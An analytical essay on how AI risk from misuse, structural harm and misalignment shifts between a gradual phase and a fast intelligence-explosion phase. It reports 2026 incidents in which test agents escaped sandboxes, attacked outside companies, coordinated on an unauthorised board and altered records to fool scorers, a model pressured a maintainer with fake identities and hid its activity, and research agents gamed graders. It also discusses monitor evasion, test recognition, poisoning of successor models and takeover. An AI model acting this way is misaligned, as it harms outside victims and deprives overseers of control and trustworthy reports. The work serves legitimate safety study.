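The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a powerful AI system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which these harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

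In an accumulative catastrophe, the final trigger can be fairly minor. Suppose a country's economy could survive the failure of 20% of its banks. Over five years, AI-assisted fraud, job losses and falling trust lower that threshold to about 8%. A cyberattack that shut down 10% of the banks would have been a manageable crisis at the start, but by the end it would bring down the economy. Investigators would probably blame the cyberattack rather than the earlier damage.

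On this account, frequent small harms can make catastrophe more likely. The damage the Japanese breaches do to trust in companies and public services might matter more than the direct harm from each leak.

The accumulative and decisive types don't match the two phases exactly. Structural harm in the gradual phase would usually be accumulative, and a takeover during the jump would be decisive. But an engineered pandemic would also be decisive, and someone could cause one while AI progress was still slow.

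Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in the past people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. Cybersecurity is a small example of the corrective feedback they leave out. When an attack exploits a forgotten password, the victim and other companies that hear about it have a strong reason to look for forgotten passwords in their own systems.

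This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but opposition doesn't guarantee a better outcome. People might fail to coordinate, especially if each company and state still benefits from using more AI. The resistance could also lead to violent conflict. Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for underestimating the possibility of major conflict as AI spreads.

### Competition between developers and states

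Competition can cause structural harm much faster than the gradual replacement of workers can. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to delay a new model for three months of safety testing. The table shows invented figures for their profits, in billions of dollars.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
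| Company A skips testing | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

Company A earns more by skipping the tests whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them, although both would have earned more if both had tested, and the public gets two untested models. A law requiring both companies to test would solve this problem within one country. Between countries, each government would also need a way to check that the other was enforcing the rule.

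The same pressure affects the companies and states that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that let AI make more decisions. States may feel they have to automate their armed forces for the same reason, even if their leaders would prefer that no state did.

Diffusion strengthens the case for misuse and structural risks because it gives more people the means to cause harm and adds competitors, which makes voluntary restraint harder. But the competition also leaves developers less time to find and fix misaligned behaviour, which weakens the case that misalignment is under control.

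It also makes the risks harder to count separately. Grey and Segerie treat races between developers as an amplifier of every other risk, not a separate category. If a company skips its safety tests to keep up with a rival and releases a misaligned model, one could blame the harm on misalignment or on competition. Counting all such cases as structural risk can make structural risk look dominant without showing that misalignment is any less dangerous.

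### Whether a few years is long enough

A gradual phase of only a few years may be too short for structural harm to become catastrophic. Davidson estimates that AI would need about a decade to spread through most of the economy. If a jump came in 2027, governments would still need human taxpayers and soldiers when it began, and people would still have most of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose.

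Historical examples don't fully answer this objection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies can change radically within years, and that governments have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. But they also say that those societies still relied on people, so people kept some influence and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. For a catastrophe to be permanent in their sense, AI would have to remove that reliance, which a few years of adoption probably wouldn't do.

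The best reply is that structural harm can last even if it is only partial. A government that automated only its police and army would free itself from an important check on its power, even if people still did most other work. It could suppress protests without worrying that officers would refuse to obey. Citizens who later wanted to reverse the decision would have to overcome those automated forces.

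Skills can also disappear before AI replaces the people who have them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon make worthless. If students avoided a profession for five years, employers would run short of recruits and have to rely on AI whether or not it was ready. A country could rebuild the profession, but that might take another decade.

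Some structural harm might not need wide deployment. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself disrupt society, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, a government that expected a rival to gain an unbeatable lead from a jump might sabotage the rival's data centres or start a war while AI was still fairly weak. This would be a structural catastrophe in a short gradual phase, and it becomes more likely as people start to believe that the jump is near.

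These replies show that a short gradual phase could do lasting structural damage, but not that such damage would usually amount to a catastrophe before the jump. How much weight to give structural risk therefore depends on when the jump comes. If it comes in 2027, the main worries are races, war and a few decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as automating the police. The whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe also becomes a worry if progress stays gradual until the late 2040s, because two decades would give institutions plenty of time to stop depending on people.

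## The case that misalignment dominates the fast phase

Once AI does most AI research, people no longer do much of the work that now keeps AI development under human control. AI systems would produce more research than people could check, and each generation would arrive before developers had learned much from the one before. Eventually the systems might be able to resist correction. Safety research would probably speed up later than research that makes AI more powerful. And if the leading developers kept their best systems to themselves, fewer outsiders could misuse them.

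Misalignment could become the largest risk even if some of these claims are wrong. If a superintelligent system did resist correction, for instance, it would hardly matter whether outsiders had access to last year's models. But a jump would make misuse more dangerous too, so misalignment would become the largest risk only if the risk from it grew faster than the others.

### Two warnings about takeover

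In November 2026 Christiano, who had long expected AI to transform the economy before any explosion, gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Even the US president would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He puts the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

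Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He thinks the risk of a takeover in that year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. If the risk in a race were 15 per cent and only a superintelligent system could take over, superintelligence arriving within the year would lead to a takeover that same year nearly half the time.

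Christiano's reasoning is partly about speed and partly about training. On speed, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists what changed his view, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. On training, developers reward a model for answers that score well, which doesn't teach it to share their goals, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that models are learning to game the grading. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Developers would have to hope that AI systems solved that problem during the intelligence explosion.

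The mathematical results are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but not that it will turn against people. That part of the warning depends on the argument about training, and the percentages are Christiano's judgement, not the output of a model. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he was criticising his own side when he wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

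The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes a stronger view. Its *The Problem* (2024) says human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that such systems would be lethal. It thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent extinction.

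MIRI's evidence for the first step includes the board game Go. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best ones. But Go is unusually easy for AI to practise because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. The example is also not evidence about what goals a system would have, and MIRI and its critics disagree most about the claim that those goals would be wrong.

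If MIRI is right, misalignment could be the largest risk overall even if a jump is unlikely. A 5 per cent chance of a jump and a 90 per cent chance that it would lead to extinction give a 4.5 per cent chance of extinction. People who think superintelligence would probably be safe would have to consider a jump much more likely to reach the same figure.

### Oversight of automated research

The simplest reason to expect people to lose track of AI-produced research is how much of it there could be. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand full-time researchers, reading at 250 words a minute, could read roughly one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which Lermen assumes computing capacity will grow, the fraction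 would fall to about one millionth in four years.

Random checks let people supervise work without reading all of it, but they catch common mistakes far more reliably than rare, deliberate ones. Suppose AI systems doing research complete a million tasks a day and people check 100 of them at random. If 1 per cent of the tasks contain a flaw, the checkers have a 63 per cent chance of finding one on the first day and will almost certainly find one within a week. But if a system sabotages just one task a day, the checkers will take about 27 years on average to find an example.

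To find rare problems, developers would need AI systems to read the output and flag anything suspicious. They would then have to trust these AI overseers, and Lermen points out that building a trustworthy overseer is itself an aim of alignment research. One common oversight method is to have a monitor read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and researchers are developing models that reason without words. An automated researcher told to make AI more efficient might adopt such a design and make its successors harder to monitor.

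People also tend to stop checking a process that usually works. Chan and colleagues warn that if people do less research themselves, they may lose the expertise to recognise problems. Teams of AI agents may need more supervision than single agents because, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they produce more effective but less aligned solutions.

An August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents develop methods for making other models safer. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. After the runs, another check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the cheating was repeating a run in the hope of a luckier score.

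This shows that developers can make automated research much easier to follow than a stream of raw tokens. It is weaker evidence that they could catch a system trying to deceive them. The researchers and the monitors were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

### Less time to learn from failures

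Even at twice the normal pace of AI progress, a company that needs 12 weeks to find and fix a flaw might not finish before its next generation of models arrives. At ten times the normal pace, those 12 weeks would bring more than two years' worth of progress, and the fix might not work on the systems in use by then.

Automated safety researchers could shorten the 12 weeks, but some of the delay comes from waiting to see what a system does. Chen and colleagues tested methods that took about half an hour of training on one chip, so their agents could try hundreds of ideas. They note that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

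Developers also learn less from tests if models behave differently during them. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos, in which the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of transcripts. When researchers examined its internal activity, they found signs that it recognised a test in 29 per cent. Suppressing that activity made misaligned behaviour modestly more common. A developer that relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of these cases, although here researchers had a way to detect them.

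Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare for misuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one, so vaccination would fall behind. Having less time is therefore a reason to expect more danger of every kind in the fast phase. It supports the claim that misalignment dominates only if mistakes with misaligned systems are harder to recover from than misuse.

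### When systems can resist correction

Today a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause development. Lermen argues that none of these options would clearly remain available with a strongly superhuman system, because it might hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement.

Such a system wouldn't need an army. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano expects the system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

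A misaligned system could also act through ordinary research. Chan and colleagues warn that it might "poison" the development of its successors. For example, a system that prepares training data could include examples that pass on its aims. The developer might replace it with a newer model without realising that the new one had the same flaw. Going back to an earlier version would help only if the developer knew which version was the last safe one.

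Mowshowitz uses the term "point of no return" for the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come well before any visible harm. In the case of the poisoned training data, people might pass it on a day when every product worked normally. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will reach that point in 2027.

All of this assumes that an AI system would want to resist. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubts that current training produces such systems. Wiblin reports Shah's argument that developers train models by trial and error on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects models to learn to seek short-term rewards. They would have little reason to develop the ambitious long-term goals that would make them seek power. Shah also thinks that most current examples of models lying and scheming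 don't resemble a competent AI pursuing such a goal.

This is a strong objection to treating every case of cheating as a small takeover attempt. A model that edits its own test results may have no goals beyond the test. But the objection is less reassuring about the fast phase, when companies will want AI to manage research projects that last for months. They may therefore train it on much longer tasks, which would reward planning ahead and overcoming obstacles. Shah expects people to see problems coming, but acknowledges some risk that AI systems will behave differently once they are powerful enough to take over.

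### Which research speeds up first

AI improves fastest at work whose results are easy to check, which includes much of capability research. Lermen points out that the best scores on one coding benchmark rose from around 20 per cent in 2024 to more than 85 per cent by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, because a model can fake them but can't fake a working program. Safety researchers also have to settle what such terms mean, for instance what counts as accepting correction when two people with authority over a system give it conflicting instructions.

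Jan Wehner, who studies AI safety, forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Wehner scored five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to speed up, using personal judgement and ratings from AI models. Capability research averaged 6.5 and safety research 5.2. Agent software, which lets models use tools and carry out longer tasks, scored highest and alignment theory lowest. One area of capability research, better algorithms for initial training, scored lower than three of the safety areas because it needs so many chips.

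The forecast depends heavily on how much weight computing power gets. Safety research scored much worse on how easy it is to measure success (3.4 against 7.5), but much better on how little it depends on computing power (8.1 against 4.5). Wehner weighted these two factors equally, so they nearly cancel out, and smaller factors determine the result. Slightly more than doubling the weight on computing power would put safety research ahead. That weighting could be more realistic in a software intelligence explosion, when a huge number of automated researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips.

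There is also direct evidence that AI can speed up some alignment research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

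Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a much larger commercial model, they found no significant improvement.

The agents also cheated in ways nobody had predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others had to judge whether pieces of code were correct, and simply ran them. This cheating is a nuisance when people can compare the result with the right answer, but in alignment research where no such answer is available, people might adopt a method that only appears to work.

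Chen and colleagues then tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and harmful responses to disguised requests. They compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of these. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

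In a smaller trial, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, close to the 72 per cent that the released version scored after Anthropic's full training. Developers would need this arrangement in a fast phase, when each generation would have to help align a stronger one, but the gap in capability between these two models was tiny.

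These experiments are good reason to think alignment research can speed up. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* also describes larger gains than its author had expected, with the size depending mostly on how conceptual the work is. But the successes are on problems that can be scored. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor to notice in weaker models. The fast phase would probably bring many new failures of this kind.

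### Where the need for safety work peaks

The danger depends on how the two kinds of research compare at each stage. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) analyses this in terms of a safety tax, the extra investment needed to keep a technology safe at a given level of capability. A companion essay, *Safety tax functions* (2024), lets the tax vary with the technology's capability, so a period of heavy spending can end with the safety problem largely solved.

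AI is unusual because it can do the research that determines its own safety tax. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety work for every four units of capability work. The table shows what share of its research budget must go to safety as AI makes each kind of work more productive.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Share of budget needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
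| None | None | 20% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 56% |
| 2 times | 10 times | 5% |

A company that keeps spending 20 per cent on safety would therefore go from safe to badly underprotected if AI made its capability research ten times as fast and its safety research only twice as fast. It might not notice, because it would be doing twice as much safety work as before.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for early human-level AI, meaning systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning. Such systems would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. To build up power independently, they might have to work through criminals, who could already be using AI for their own purposes. To set up a rival laboratory, they would need enormous computing power and have to keep a large organisation secret. They could try to influence a leading laboratory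 from inside, but its staff could look for signs of this and would still control the buildings and machines.

This assumes that laboratories actually look, and that human-level systems are no more dangerous together than individually. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run millions of automated researchers, and a coordinated group that large might achieve things no human organisation could. An early system might also cause a catastrophe indirectly by poisoning a much more capable successor. The tax is low in Cotton-Barratt's sense only if developers prevent flaws from passing from one generation of systems to the next.

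The tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before then, automation advances at a human pace in every field, so no field can get far ahead of the others. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, it can probably automate every kind of research. In between, it might be superhuman at some fields and mediocre at others, and the gap between capability and safety research could become very large.

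In principle, safety research could get ahead of capability research. Cotton-Barratt accepts this, but replies that the period would still be dangerous as long as there was some chance of capability research getting ahead instead. Capability research also has better metrics and probably requires less philosophical judgement, which are reasons to expect it to lead. And people may not yet agree on which technical approaches are dangerous, which would make it harder for companies and states to agree to accept a high safety tax.

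Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably fall again as AI approaches strong superintelligence. He argues that there must be some way to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking, even if the first designs need a lot of supervision. With further research, developers could find designs that are safe by construction. By then, moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the general theory, and people would have had practice at aligning dangerous systems.

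The fall depends on humanity getting through the peak with systems it can trust to do that research. If misaligned systems developed the theory, the theory could be wrong in ways people couldn't detect. A new type of AI might also make earlier methods obsolete, though Cotton-Barratt expects some general lessons to survive.

In a reply to the essay, Will Aldred questioned another assumption, that AI systems nearing strong superintelligence would be philosophically competent. Aldred put the chance of such competence at 30 or 40 per cent unless developers made a special effort, even if the systems were trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt answered that the argument requires AI to reason well about questions that have factual answers but can't be tested directly, such as whether a proposed system would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. It doesn't require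 AI to settle questions such as the nature of morality. Developers could select for the necessary reasoning skill by training AI on simpler problems with known answers.

If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, the greatest danger comes some way into the fast phase. A company could automate its research, see no disaster for several months and conclude that its safety methods were adequate, just as the required investment was rising. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture and offers it mainly to start a discussion.

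### Misuse by outsiders

During a jump, the leading developers might stop releasing their best systems, and their competitors would fall behind. Outsiders would still have the models they had before. If the yearly chance of outsiders causing a catastrophe through misuse stayed at 2 per cent while the chance of one from misalignment rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent, misuse's share of the combined risk would fall from 80 to 17 per cent.

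The fall in misuse's share of the risk also depends on companies keeping their secrets. According to Constantin, Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thinks better security would take months, possibly a year. A more capable intruder, such as a foreign intelligence agency, could presumably steal the same work during a jump.

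Theft would also make misalignment harder to deal with. If a company discovered its systems were becoming dangerous, it might be afraid to slow down because a rival with the stolen methods could overtake it. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, though he admits that few people agree.

People with legitimate access to the leading systems could misuse them to seize power. If that danger grew as fast as misalignment risk, a fall in the share of risk from misuse by outsiders would not be enough to make misalignment dominant.

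### If the fast phase is narrow or long

AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at persuasion, strategy or running a business. Chan and colleagues point out that this would give society more time to respond. A system with narrow skills could still do a lot of damage, but it would struggle to keep control of a country or the supply chains for its own chips and electricity, so people would have a better chance of recovering from a mistake.

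How reassuring this is depends on which skills come first. AI research is a fairly narrow skill, so a narrow system could build a more general one. Hacking skills would help a system escape supervision. It would be safest for AI to become very good at alignment research before it became good at strategy or hacking, but alignment research is harder to score than hacking.

Bottlenecks could also stretch the fast phase from months to years. If developers had to wait for long training runs or new chips, people would have more time to study each generation, but they would also spend longer with systems that were dangerous and not yet well understood. If the risk of a takeover were 2 per cent a month, the total over six months would be about 11 per cent. Over three years, the monthly risk would have to be below about 0.3 per cent for the total to be lower, so a longer phase would be safer only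 if people used the extra time to reduce the risk that far.

A longer phase would also let competitors catch up with the leader, and a superhuman system might then spread to many companies and states while it was still hard to control. Misuse and competition would become serious dangers again before anyone had solved misalignment.

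## Risks that cross the boundary between the phases

In the summer of 2026, before any jump, AI systems attacked real companies and people without anyone telling them to. A strict division of AI risk accounts poorly for such cases because it assigns misalignment to the fast phase. It also accounts poorly for misuse and structural harm during a jump, and for dangers that start in one phase and cause harm in the other.

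### Test agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a piece of software to break into, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many got around both restrictions, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data.

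METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board over one week, and 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. Some agents also tried to alter records of what they had done, mostly to fool the automatic scorer. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

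Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, took part in the attack. Because the agents influenced each other, that figure doesn't measure how likely any one of them was to attack by itself. One agent hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. The incident is closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures, so it is little evidence of how often such failures happen. It is more useful for judging their severity, because a bad idea from one agent spread to hundreds within hours.

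The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

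Anthropic found four more incidents in its own hacking tests. Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of records for similar cases.

| Tests | Runs examined | Runs with unauthorised action against outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
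| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| Anthropic, first search | About 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

These rates aren't comparable. Most of the 481 million runs gave the model no chance to reach an outsider, and Anthropic counted only cases about as severe as the ones it already knew of. AISI also counted less severe actions, used a very hard challenge, allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed.

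Impossible tasks seem to be a common trigger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about automated AI research, where a company would give its newest models long, difficult tasks inside its own network, perhaps before adding all the protections that customers get. There has also been at least one case outside testing, in which, according to Anthropic, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

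These misalignment incidents did little harm compared with misuse in the same year. Companies in Japan alone filed 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, and attackers using AI may have caused many of them. The incidents are therefore consistent with the claim that misuse does more damage in the gradual phase, but they show that misalignment is already causing some harm.

### Honest mistakes and misalignment

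Whether the AISI incident was misalignment depends on what the model knew. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed this, the incident counts as an accident under Google DeepMind's safety plan, because it didn't know it would cause harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator. They edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

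Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed from the model supported the conclusion that let it continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

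This is good evidence against an honest mistake but no evidence of a plan to gain power. Anthropic likewise found no goal beyond the exercise in its own four incidents. That fits Rohin Shah's view that most current misbehaviour doesn't resemble a competent AI system pursuing a long-term aim. A model that will harm strangers to finish a task could still do great damage if the task were important enough and the model capable enough.

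The incidents are also evidence about whether developers can find and fix such flaws before a jump. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent or less for three newer Claude models, which looks like a successful fix.

But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. In Anthropic's own simulations, two of these models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 in one of the scenarios. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so even the 30 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic also found less biased reasoning in a separate test,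 so some real improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

By contrast, the rate in AISI's scenarios rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were fake, so it might behave differently in a real test. Still, fixes for one generation's flaws don't automatically carry over to the next, and a more capable model may attack more often simply because fewer practical obstacles stop it. Mythos 5 mostly cited such obstacles when it held back.

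Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic studied, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Developers did discover these flaws while their systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, as the argument about the gradual phase requires. But they discovered them because something went wrong outside the test, and finding flaws that way is dangerous once systems are more capable.

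### Misalignment that does its damage slowly

The incidents of 2026 were easy to recognise once someone looked, but *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a kind of misalignment that might never produce an incident. In the first part of its story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour that eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

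An invented example shows how the first part could work. A hospital uses an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the list falls from 10,000 patients to 6,000. The system got 1,000 people treated sooner and discouraged 3,000 others from seeking treatment. Managers see only the length of the list, so they consider the system a great success, and other hospitals buy it. If the managers notice the problem and start measuring patient satisfaction too, the system may get better at getting patients to say they are satisfied.

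People might find it hard to notice such problems everywhere at once. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems could be numerous and fast, and have far more data about their fields than any person has seen. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand its field quite well. If AI took over deployment, there might be nobody left who knew what a hospital's figures meant, for example.

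Neither part of Christiano's story depends on AI research speeding up. The breakdowns in the second part could be sudden even if every AI system had improved steadily, because the patterns could spread unnoticed for years before causing visible harm.

The hospital case could be called structural risk instead of misalignment. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, whereas the hospital's system pursues a poor substitute for what its owner wanted. The difference is slight, though, because the managers did ask for a shorter list. If one hospital dropped the system, the others would keep it, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the conditions matter more than any one agent. How much of the gradual phase's risk comes from misalignment therefore depends partly on how people classify such cases.

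The risk from slow misalignment, like that from structural harm, depends heavily on how long the slow phase lasts. If progress stays gradual until the 2040s, slow misalignment could become one of the largest risks of the whole period, even without a fast phase.

### Attack and defence during a jump

Misuse could also remain a major danger after the jump starts. AI would speed up both attack and defence, but it would speed up defence much less where defence depends on physical work, as in Chan and colleagues' example of viruses and vaccines.

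Suppose an attacker without AI needs 500 days to design a dangerous virus, and defenders without AI need 60 days to design a vaccine and another 200 to manufacture and administer it. If AI makes all design work ten times as fast, the attacker's time falls from 500 days to 50, while the defenders' time falls only from 260 to 206. Even if AI designed the vaccine instantly, manufacturing and administering it would still take 200 days. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass a million cases in about 93 days.

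The example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because making a virus also takes laboratory work that AI can't speed up as much. But an attacker has to make only a small amount of the virus, while defenders have to produce and deliver every dose. Models might also become able to help with biological attacks before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

Hacking is more evenly balanced between attackers and defenders, because both do most of their work on computers. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep up, but note that human organisations may slow it down. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company takes 14 days to install the fix, the company has 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is open to attack for 13 days unless it also automates its updates.

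All this assumes that attackers can use the new systems. If the leading developers kept their best models to themselves, the risk would come mainly from people who stole a model or already worked with one.

### Stolen models and stolen methods

A thief could take a model's weights or its developer's training methods. The thief could use the weights immediately and without the developer's safeguards. During a jump, however, a stolen model would soon be out of date. If progress were ten times faster than normal, the model would fall as far behind in one month as it normally would in ten.

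Stolen methods would stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because the thief could use them to train new models. But training new models takes many chips, so methods are most useful to rival companies and states, while a small criminal group would get more from the weights.

The difference shrinks once a model can do AI research, because a thief can then use the stolen weights to run automated researchers. If OpenAI could run 20 million of them, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a thief with a hundredth of OpenAI's computing capacity could run 200,000. A state that stole such a model shortly before the jump could start its own, slower feedback loop.

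The thief would also get any flaws in the model, probably without the staff who understood them, so a theft that began as misuse could end in a takeover by a misaligned system. Some security measures protect against both thieves and a company's own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company responded partly by tightening control over which people and systems can access its model weights.

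### Checks on power

Courts, rival parties, competing companies and foreign armies all limit what any one group can do. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and a jump in AI capability could let someone do that.

A state with a modest lead in AI could gain a decisive one. If AI progress were ten times faster, the average seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones would amount to almost six years of progress at the normal pace. A military that far ahead in hacking might be able to disable a rival's defences, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to strike first. Within a state, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to work out how to persuade the officials whose support they needed.

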